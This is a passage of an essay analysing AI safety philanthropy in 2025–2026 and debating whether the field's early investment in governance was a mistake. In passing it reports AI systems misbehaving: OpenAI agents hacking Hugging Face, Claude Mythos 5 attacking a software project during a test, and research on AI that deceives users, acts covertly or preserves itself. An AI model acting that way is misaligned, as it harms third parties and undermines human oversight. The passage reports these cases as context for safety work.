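| AI governance | No published total | No published total | No published total |

If the technical research figure is part of the wider one, research rose from 27 per cent of the total in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025. The rest went to security, such as protecting models from theft, and to field-building, which covers training, events and shared offices. Some field-building also helps governance, since a course or conference can serve future policy advisers as well as engineers. The billion dollars therefore covers more than alignment research.

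Funding increased sharply in the summer of 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had already approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution. That grant exceeded its total funding for technical safety research the year before.

Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that may be trying to deceive their users. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

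Staff numbers have grown less than these sums suggest. Redwood had 10 staff in the 2025 count. Even if it grew to 50, the new grant would come to about $700,000 per person per year. Some of that pays for computing, and Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to offer higher salaries because they compete with AI companies that can pay safety researchers millions of dollars a year. A think tank needs little computing and doesn't usually have to outbid AI companies for staff, so a dollar spent on governance probably employs more people than a dollar spent on technical work.

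### What went to governance

Coefficient's headline totals leave out grants from its governance team, and its public grant lists can't be used to calculate the missing amount. Manifund found that Coefficient's main AI fund, which covers both technical and governance work, listed $324.3 million of grants for 2025. That is $27 million less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed to technical safety, security and field-building alone.

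The lists are incomplete. Coefficient's chief executive explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) that the database generally omits grants paid for by donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money. The gap is larger for 2026. The main AI fund's list in November omitted the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute, which total at least $240 million, about as much as the 75 listed grants combined.

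Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI governance can still be roughly estimated. In a job advertisement that autumn, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, it expected its whole catastrophic-risk division to give over $500 million that year. Subtracting $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building and $65 million for biosecurity leaves about $84 million. Most of that probably went to AI governance, though it also had to cover forecasting and a few special projects. Because the $500 million figure is an approximate forecast, the estimate could easily be off by tens of millions.

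On that estimate, Coefficient gave perhaps half as much to governance as to technical research in 2025. The change from 2024 is unknown because Coefficient has not published a total for the whole division for that year.

Individual grants show that governance organisations at least kept their funding after the reversal began. According to Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the largest private body on the non-technical list, received two grants totalling $1 million in November 2024 and two more, worth about $3.4 million, in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records that later that year the funder recommended $11.5 million over two years for a think tank that works on AI standards and control of computing power. These grants could be exceptions, but a funder abandoning policy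 would be unlikely to make them.

In the autumn 2025 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving also called governance its "largest AI team", with 11 people against six on technical safety, and said the team aimed to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure is doubtful for the governance team alone, because Coefficient's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, an advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, gives the same aim for the whole AI fund. The second advertisement sought someone to build up the governance field's skills in polling, media work and advertising campaigns, which the field had mostly avoided in its years of quiet briefings.

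In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, to run its work on US AI policy. Coefficient's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) explains that this split the old governance team in two. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the whole team, kept international policy and other governance work.

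Each new grantmaker on Watney's team will allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. If three of them allocated $30 million each, the total would exceed the $84 million estimated above for 2025. Coefficient therefore seems to have been expanding both kinds of work, with technical research some way ahead.

### The other funders

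Coefficient dominates the field's finances less than it did. Manifund compiled these estimates of AI safety giving, last updated on 1 November 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Main interests in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical work, governance, field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Model safety, defences against biological and cyber threats, young people |
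| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Policy and research, mostly through advice to wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million | International cooperation, and safety and governance capacity in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Efforts to restrict AI, and some technical work |
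| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Whatever its panel of evaluators recommends |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly individuals and new projects |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, and Coefficient's share falls from 72 to 54 per cent. Both totals count some money twice, because these funders also give to one another. The 2026 column includes both payments and amounts the funders hope to give. Longview has since taken down the page with its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Macroscopic's figure is the most it might give to all its causes, including animal welfare.

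Governance is a substantial part of what these funders support. Astralis, which refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, expects to give $100 million and names the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI among its grantees. Macroscopic names only one AI programme, which is governance. Jaan Tallinn, who set up the pot of money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences lean towards research, but neither had much of a governance programme to cut.

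The Long-Term Future Fund, a source of flexible money, had given $5–6 million a year through 2024 but recorded $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over some kinds of grants, including ones close to policy. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced a successor that will support technical safety and governance. The old fund's closure is the clearest case of a funder having trouble with policy grants, but the problem came from the fund's own institution, and the amounts were small.

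A grant database could settle the question if it classified every grant by type of work. Trace, which Manifund launched in 2026, comes closest. It covers $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels and that they may be wrong. The database also fills gaps with estimates, and it itemises only 9 per cent of the money for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A table of technical and governance funding based on Trace would therefore look more precise than it is.

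### The longer record

Another dataset contains 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a grant or an important paper. Governance was the largest single subject from 2024 onwards, with 26 of the 82 events that did not involve money. The technical subjects together made up about 60 per cent.

These figures are poor evidence of whether staff and funding moved back to technical work. They combine January 2024 to June 2026 into one period, so they can't show what changed after the reversal. Many of the governance events are summits and laws, and a summit that dropped safety from its agenda counts as much as one that added it. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones, and warns that the number of events reflects how much someone collected.

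The dataset's paper counts are more useful because they come year by year from a single search. It found 890 safety papers in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. Output more than doubled in 2024, before the reversal took hold, and grew by 74 per cent in 2025. Technical research was clearly growing very fast before politics turned against safety, though any policy researchers who returned to technical work in 2025 might not have published until 2026.

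The pattern is similar for new organisations. The dataset lists 24 founded in 2024 and 7 in 2025. Many of those founded in 2024 were small technical specialists, including several interpretability startups, and most of that year came before Newsom's veto. The 2025 count may be lower only because the newest groups had not yet been noticed.

The dataset's funding figures are useful mainly for showing how far technical giving had fallen. By its count, Open Philanthropy's technical giving fell from a peak of $81.7 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is higher, at $46 million, so the dataset missed some grants or used a narrower definition. By either figure, 2024 was a poor year for technical research funding. The 2025 total of $157 million was more than three times Coefficient's 2024 figure but less than twice the 2021 peak.

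The dataset also records $268 million of venture capital for safety startups, most of it for companies that protect AI systems from attack. Investors can expect a return from companies that sell security software or tools for inspecting models, but no one has found a way to profit from writing template legislation. Technical work therefore has a source of money that governance work lacks, whatever happens in politics.

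### Technical governance and other labels

Some work could count as either technical or policy work. Coefficient's governance team invited proposals until January 2026 for projects in "technical AI governance, policy, law" and international coordination. If an engineer designs a chip that can prove what its owner used it for, and a diplomat needs the result, a grant database could classify the project as either.

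Epoch AI is a good example of the problem. The 2025 count lists it twice, with 5 technical and 20 non-technical staff. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million for it over three years, more than twice what it had given Epoch in the previous four. Muehlhauser, the governance lead, was one of two people who recommended the grant, but Coefficient announced it alongside Redwood's grant in a post whose totals cover technical safety, security and field-building. A reader could reasonably count the $68 million as either technical or policy funding.

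Redwood is a technical laboratory, but some of its work also matters to regulators. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside organisations. Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation, the kind of work a government agency would normally do after a serious aviation accident. A larger technical budget can therefore strengthen oversight of AI companies even when no law requires it.

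None of this proves that anyone relabelled governance work as technical to escape an unpopular subject. Proof would require examples of projects whose descriptions became more technical while their staff and aims stayed the same, and no one has published such a comparison.

### Why technical funding grew

Coefficient gives two reasons for its expansion in 2026. Its leaders now expect very powerful AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be large enough to use the money when it comes. Hiring takes time, so they think a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, another post by Coefficient staff, says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on safety and governance over the next several years.

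A funder building a policy team in Washington would have good reason not to announce that politics had defeated it, so these explanations alone should not settle the matter. The timing and the spending on other causes are better evidence.

Technical funding grew faster in 2026, as the politics were improving, than in 2025, when the political defeat was fresh. This suggests that the defeat did not drive the growth. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because its staff might spend their time starting new organisations instead. By September, it expected to give more than $1 billion. Between those months, Claude Mythos and the summer's incidents had made governments more interested in AI risk.

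Coefficient's biosecurity spending rose 2.2 times in 2025, almost the same rate as its spending on technical safety, security and field-building, which rose 2.1 times. The funder was also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals in 2026. Donors' willingness to spend faster explains all of these increases, whereas a defeat over AI regulation can hardly explain larger grants for farm animals.

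There is some evidence of a political cause for the 2025 jump in technical research, which outpaced the growth in biosecurity. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, Berger called progress on policy in 2024 "disappointing" and technical safety research "increasingly fruitful" in the same sentence. He mentioned the veto of SB 1047, Congress's failure to legislate and the new lobby against safety rules. His remarks could easily be read to mean that funding was going to the work that was succeeding.

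Berger also wrote that more capable models had made it possible to test old predictions, such as that an AI system might act to preserve itself. Coefficient set up a new technical team in response and invited proposals for at least $40 million of grants. He thought it should have expanded earlier, and blamed the delay on trouble hiring senior staff and on disappointing results from past technical grants. On this account, Coefficient would have wanted to spend more on technical research in 2025 even if Newsom had signed the bill.

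Political disappointment may have made that decision easier, since research had less competition for funding. But the governance team was still the larger of the two at the end of the year, and Coefficient was advertising for more people to join it.

Both teams were short of staff rather than money. In a 2026 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving called people its "biggest constraint" and said that each grantmaker was already responsible for more than $10 million a year. When staff are scarce, the division of money depends partly on which team can spend quickly. The technical team's six people were giving away about $150 million a year, or $25 million each, and laboratories can spend large sums on computing. If the governance team gave away about $84 million, its 11 people averaged less than $8 million each. Policy grants may be smaller and slower to arrange, particularly when the funder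 has to consider how hostile politicians will see each one.

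## Whether the bet on governance was a mistake

In 2022 and 2023, the safety field put a large share of its growth into governance. It had fewer people and less money at the time, whereas by 2026 it had enough money to expand technical and governance work together. Several people in or near the field have since called the earlier investment in governance a mistake, but they don't all mean the same thing.

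### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

A decision can be sensible given what people knew at the time and still turn out badly. A family that insures a house that never burns down loses money, but buying the insurance was sensible. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order therefore doesn't by itself show that the bet on governance was a mistake. A critic would also have to show that donors and staff should have seen the danger in 2022 or 2023 and had a better option.

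Suppose a donor in 2023 can spend a sum on either technical research or governance. The numbers here are invented, and the units measure how much the money reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Technical research yields 10 units whatever happens in politics. Governance yields 28 units if politicians are interested in AI risk when the important decisions come, because trained people and draft laws will be ready. If politicians lose interest for good, governance yields −2, because the campaign will have created organised opponents and little else. If interest returns with probability p, the expected value of governance is 28p − 2(1 − p), or 30p − 2.

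| Chance that interest returns | Expected value of governance | Value of technical research | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Technical research |
| 40% | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 60% | 16 | 10 | Governance |

A donor who reasonably estimates a 60 per cent chance that interest will return should choose governance. If interest never returns, the donor gets −2 instead of 10, but the decision was still good. A donor who thinks the chance is only 20 per cent and chooses governance anyway has made a bad decision, even if interest does return and the donor gets 28 units. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened in 2025 and still disagree about whether the field made a mistake, because they started with different estimates.

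Political interest returned in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. This doesn't prove that a return was likely in 2023. But a donor at the time had some reason to expect one, because models were improving quickly and the last surprising one, ChatGPT, had made politicians interested within months.

The same probability also affects how hard to push. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) asked a month before Trump took office whether safety advocates had "jumped the gun". He answered that they should have pushed harder if 2023 was their only chance, because the measures they won were too weak and temporary. But if more chances were coming, they had pushed too hard, making enemies and losing credibility for laws that mostly failed. The revival of interest in 2026 therefore supports the decision to invest in governance, but also Leicht's complaint about seeking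 binding rules so early.

Leicht argued that early rules have two drawbacks. A law about future dangers imposes paperwork immediately but brings no noticeable benefit for years. Advocates also have to describe those dangers vividly, and officials remember the descriptions but forget the caveats. By his account, warnings about AI-designed pathogens left some decision-makers more alarmed than the evidence justified, and the advocates lost credibility when early studies found limited risk. The loss of credibility may have been temporary, because by 2026 several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Leicht accepted that his argument would be weaker if AI became dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents as a warning.

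Critics make four main arguments that the bet was a mistake. Events since 2023 can test parts of each one, but each also depends on a guess about what would have happened if the field had acted differently:

| Argument | What the record can test | What nobody can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gains were easy to undo | How much survived 2025 | Whether Congress would have passed a law instead |
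| Safety became partisan | Whether Republicans stayed hostile | Whether they would otherwise have been friendlier |
| Research lost people and money | What the existing researchers achieved | What additional researchers would have achieved |
| Persuading governments speeds up the race | Whether governments took over AI development | Whether they would have noticed AI's power anyway |

### Gains that were easy to undo

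*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April, is a retrospective by someone who changed their mind. The writer helped propose the first "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to halt development if tests find dangerous capabilities. In 2024 the writer thought the field had a reasonable plan. Companies' promises and government red lines would buy time for researchers to get useful work out of AI systems that were powerful but still controllable. Researchers would then turn that work into technical and political solutions. The writer admits that this last step received the least thought. One reader objected that the plan belonged to a particular group of researchers, not to the whole field.

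By 2026 the writer thought many of the governance plans had failed, in ways that reflected poorly on the writer's own "naivete", but still answered no to the question in the title.

The argument from fragility has three premises: the field's American gains rested on executive action, a hostile president might well undo them, and the field could have won something more durable.

The first premise is true of the federal government but not of the field's work as a whole. The EU's AI Act is legislation, and so was SB 1047, which failed for other reasons. Companies' promises were fragile too. The second part of *Have we already lost?* reports that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, that xAI has plausibly broken its own already, and that Anthropic later relaxed the policy it had pioneered. Trump's election doesn't explain why the first versions of the other companies'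 policies were loose. Federal and company commitments were both weak because a single president or company could withdraw them.

The second premise is the best evidence of a bad decision, because everyone knew in October 2023 that the winner of an election about a year away could revoke Biden's order. But a temporary gain can be worth having if it takes little effort, and some of the guidance that agencies wrote under the order outlived it. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later told the journalist Ezra Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office, according to an excerpt in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. This describes the safety institute fairly well, since the next administration kept it, but not the reporting duty, which was dropped.

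Nobody can test the third premise. The parties shared control of Congress in 2023 and 2024, and Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models by December 2026, even after Mythos and a summer of alarming incidents. It is hard to believe that a different request from advocates would have produced one in 2023. The Commerce Department could more realistically have finished its permanent reporting rule in time, which would probably have delayed repeal by some months.

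### Working with one party

An executive order that only one party wanted may also have made the other party hostile. Leicht blamed the field's alliances as well as its closeness to Biden's officials. In Europe, safety advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. When the whole Act nearly failed, they had to help save it, which associated them with a large coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier for opponents to say that the bill's supporters simply wanted less AI. The opponents also got to know one another, so they could organise faster next time.

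It is partly true that advocates worked mostly with one side. But in Britain they worked with a Conservative government, and in Washington the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott shared a licensing plan with staff from both parties. Some people in the field make their politics obvious. *Have we already lost?* called Trump's administration "exceedingly stupid, corrupt, and chaotic". A reader replied that nobody can solve a national problem if half the voters believe they are hated, and suggested that Anthropic could have won credibility on the right by publicly tackling racial bias in language models.

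It is much harder to show that this association caused Trump's hostility. Most of the Biden orders he revoked had nothing to do with AI, and leading Democrats had opposed SB 1047 too. Leicht himself wrote in February 2025 that external causes, including a swing in mood against Democrats and against regulating technology, were "a genuine part of the answer".

An anonymous remark about Trump's cancelled signing ceremony in May 2026 fits both explanations. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that one source said Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". If the first half is right, Trump would have disliked the order whoever proposed it. The second half suggests that the field's reputation hurt. Trump signed a very similar order within two weeks, so the reputation did some harm but didn't decide the outcome.

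Events have weakened the premise that the hostility would last. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press commentary, quoted a Verge journalist saying that the White House had "pulled a 180" on oversight. Republicans in Congress co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and a year earlier 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium on state laws. The White House did oppose a Republican transparency bill in Utah, but that dispute was within the party.

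Britain offers a rough comparison, because the Conservatives started its safety work and Labour continued it. UK AISI kept working on the same subject and got more money, while its American counterpart lost much of its independence. That suggests support from both parties helps to protect an institution. But it didn't produce a law in Britain, where Labour abandoned its promised bill. A more bipartisan American campaign might likewise have made the safety institute more secure without producing binding rules for developers.

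### People and money that research might have used

Few of the retrospectives explicitly defend the argument from opportunity cost. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, comes closest in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that the field gave up its original goal of understanding intelligence scientifically and turned to recruitment, influence and small improvements to existing systems. He thinks most governance work is "even more prone to backfiring" than most alignment research, because politics is so adversarial. The only governance outcome he considers safe to aim for is justified trust between the main actors, such as rival AI companies or the United States and China.

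This argument works only if governance took people and money that research could have used, and the research would have been worth more. The September 2025 headcount implies about 300 more governance staff than in 2022, not counting government offices. Many people who are good at drafting laws would make poor interpretability researchers, so only some of these staff could have done technical work instead. If a quarter of them had (the fraction is a guess), the technical workforce of about 620 would have been 12 per cent larger, which would have helped the field but not transformed it.

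Money was probably not the main limit on technical research either, since Coefficient Giving blamed its low spending in 2024 partly on trouble hiring senior staff. The critics have a better case about grantmakers. Coefficient's governance team was larger than its technical one, and if some of its members could have worked on technical grants instead, technical groups might have got their money sooner.

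The value of the additional research is even less certain. The second part of *Have we already lost?* says that none of the ambitious technical programmes of 2024 had produced major results by 2026, including efforts to explain in detail how neural networks work and plans for AI systems that do science without pursuing goals. Simpler methods did better. The third part notes that models were still bad at acting covertly and that their written reasoning was still fairly honest, so monitoring it was useful. That assessment dates from April 2026, three months before Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test, so it may not remain true.

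Ngo's objection to technical work further weakens the argument from opportunity cost. He says a small group of alignment researchers contributed greatly to the methods behind large language models and ChatGPT, and so sped up the technology they were trying to make safe. The second post of *What just happened?* argues that the boundary between alignment research and research that only makes models more capable has eroded. If he is right, moving money from governance into ordinary alignment research could have made things worse.

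The exception he trusts is "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how a system with goals makes decisions. An early contributor to that subject replied to his post that agent foundations has little to do with aligning the AI systems companies are building now, and called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Other readers asked how he knew a better path had existed. Capabilities may have advanced faster than alignment simply because they were easier to advance.

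Anthropic may also have drawn more people away from independent technical research than think tanks did. *Have we already lost?* estimates that the company now employs more than half of the field's talent, with the most skilled people weighted more heavily. The estimate is based on an impression rather than a count, and readers disputed it. Still, a young engineer choosing between jobs in 2024 was probably more tempted by Anthropic than by a policy institute.

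### The argument that persuasion speeds up the race

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, rejects the field's political strategy altogether. Eleven days after Trump revoked Biden's order, Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that advocates would be worse off if they succeeded. His argument runs roughly as follows:

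1. Safety advocates are trying to convince governments that AI is enormously powerful and too dangerous to leave to private companies.
2. For the past hundred years, whenever someone has convinced the US government that a new technology is powerful, it has developed that technology for military purposes.
3. A convinced government would therefore move AI research into military programmes, probably with the same researchers, instead of stopping it.
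4. Any delay along the way would not help, because American institutions are getting worse at handling hard problems.

Landau-Taylor supports the argument with the field's history. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by the organisation now called MIRI. OpenAI's founders were partly inspired by a safety conference, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff then started Anthropic in the name of safety. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement why raising awareness wouldn't simply encourage people to build AI faster. He says both knew the objection, and neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm.

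The history is mostly right, and Ngo, an insider, gives much the same account. He adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, though another partner at Thiel's firm seems to have pushed harder for the investment. This history is a good reason to worry about unintended effects. But governments have a power that entrepreneurs lack. An entrepreneur who becomes convinced that AI is powerful can start a company but can't forbid anyone else to build it.

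The first premise exaggerates what most policy organisations wanted. They supported measures such as safety institutes, reporting duties and audits, none of which would transfer AI development to the state. Governments could also have learned that AI was powerful without the field's help, from ChatGPT, the companies' own lobbying and competition with China. A commenter on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* pointed out in 2023 that China had regulated deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI although few people there worried about extinction, and that the European Commission had drafted the AI Act before those worries became widespread. The commenter thought that parts of Biden's order did show the field's influence. The field probably had more effect on which risks governments worried about than on whether they paid attention to AI.

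The second premise is too sweeping. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, although it knew how powerful such weapons could be. Landau-Taylor compares safety advocates to the environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning plants. This comparison works against his argument, because those campaigners did hold back a powerful technology that the government had spent heavily to develop. But he is right that a government that takes a technology seriously will usually want to have it, and that safety advocates can't control whether it responds to their claims about the technology's power or their warnings about its danger.

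The record so far supports part of the third premise. Under Trump, the security services gained authority over frontier models, and worry about the lead over China delayed even a voluntary scheme. Landau-Taylor expected exactly this reaction. But in December 2026 private companies were still building the leading models, and no military laboratory had replaced Anthropic or OpenAI. When Mythos frightened officials, they restricted access and arranged tests.

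The officials keenest on racing were often those least persuaded by the field, a fact that both critics and defenders of the bet can use. Vance and Sacks accepted that AI was powerful but dismissed most of the warnings about it. A defender would say that they got this view from the technology industry. A critic would answer that years of talk about superintelligence had helped form the industry's view. The dispute can't be settled, because nobody knows what Vance and Sacks would have believed without that talk.

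Leicht wrote in March 2025 that the shift of AI into national security was not inevitable. If that is right, advocates who presented safety as a security problem may share some responsibility for it. But governments were already moving that way, and organisations such as CAIP were too small to have had much effect on the White House.

The fourth premise leaves out the main reason for wanting a delay. Most people who want to "buy time" want it for technical research, which accumulates even while governments get worse. Landau-Taylor says the arguments that AI is dangerous justify technical research, so he should accept that more years of it could be valuable. Their value would depend on the research, and the disappointing results of the ambitious programmes should make people less confident that it would be high.

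Landau-Taylor would rather the field tried to improve universities, companies and government in general. That advice makes most sense if, as he believes, there is no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. It looks worse now, because in April 2026 *Have we already lost?* suggested that AI might do nearly all programming by 2028, and few institutions reform themselves in two years. Landau-Taylor says that if he were convinced superintelligence was close, he would want it sooner, before the government declined further. That preference requires a lot of confidence that today's government could cope.

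An alarmed government could also help alignment more than capabilities. AI companies already spend enormous sums on making models more capable, so public money would add relatively little there. Alignment research is such a small field that a modest government programme makes a difference, as Britain's £27 million Alignment Project did.

Ngo shares part of Landau-Taylor's worry and lists persuading the US government to take very advanced AI more seriously among four mistakes the field keeps making. A reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, accepts some of his list but not this item. It argues that safety-minded people have little influence inside companies such as xAI, and that alerting the government is one of the few ways to restrain a developer that doesn't share their concerns. This is a strong reason to want some kind of regulation, but an alarmed government might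 still regulate badly.

### What survived and who was ready

Defenders of the bet can point to much that lasted. The EU's duties for frontier developers took effect on schedule, SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. UK AISI grew, and CAISI still tests models. Leicht had already called the safety institutes the main success of the first two years. He thought that founding them made few enemies and that they could build the expertise and reputation that would matter when politicians became interested again. He would have spent more of the field's effort on funding and protecting them, and less on early regulation. The third part of *Have we already lost?* also lists the institutes' survival and the public's distrust of AI among the reasons for hope.

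The strength of this defence depends on how much credit the field deserves. Politicians might have created something like UK AISI without the field's help, and SB 53 owes a great deal to the experts Newsom appointed after he vetoed SB 1047. But safety organisations sponsored SB 1047, the source of much of SB 53, and one of them also worked on SB 53. Their influence is easier to trace in these bills than at a summit attended by 28 countries.

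The other part of the defence is that the field had people and ideas ready in 2026, and some of this is clearly true. UK AISI could test Mythos quickly only because it had staff who already knew how to run such a test. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both needed the US government's approval, in practice, before releasing their newest models widely. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) said this would have been "unthinkable just months ago". It also described a messy process, with threats of export controls and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed.

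The mess is a reason to think the field could have prepared better. Ready-made legislation might have given officials clearer powers and companies clearer rules. CAIP had drafted such a bill but ran out of money a year before politicians wanted one. A commenter on *Our current big stupid*, a forum discussion about preparing for greater political will, complained that much of the governance field worked only on ideas already politically acceptable. The commenter added that some people in government couldn't discuss their plans openly, so there may have been more preparation than the few public proposals suggest.

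Trump's June order is modest but leaves room for stronger oversight. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the order rules out compulsory licensing but builds much of the structure a compulsory system would need. A later Congress could use that structure.

In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people to spend 2026 preparing for the period just after the midterm elections, and to pass legislation before the next primaries made compromise harder. That period began in November. If Congress passes a serious frontier law in 2027 using ideas that safety organisations developed, the bet on governance will look much better than it did in early 2025. If it doesn't, the bet's defenders will have to rely mainly on the institutes and the state and European laws.

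### Governance without enough advocacy

A third group, including Green-Lowe of CAIP and Alfour of ControlAI, thinks the field was right to choose governance but did too little open advocacy. On this view, private briefings gave politicians information but no reason to act on it once industry pushed back.

Alfour offers ControlAI's record in Britain as evidence. In just over a year, it briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign about binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. He says the people who had advised a more cautious message "were wrong".

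They were wrong to expect politicians to refuse to listen. The figures are weaker evidence about policy, because lawmakers who agree to a briefing may already be sympathetic, and supporting a campaign is easy for them. Blunt advocacy may have helped strengthen Parliament's demands for a frontier law, but by December 2026 it had not persuaded ministers to pass one.

Public support alone might not have been enough, since Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 even though most voters favoured it in polls. Advocates can answer that voters didn't care strongly enough to punish him, and that only years of campaigning could have changed this.

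The charge that the field underfunded advocacy depends least on hindsight. Anyone could see in 2023 that access to officials would end when they left office, and that building public support or training good lobbyists takes years. Advocacy received so little of the field's money that donors could have doubled its share without closing a laboratory or cancelling many briefings. Donors who feared that clumsy advocates would do harm could have paid to train better ones.
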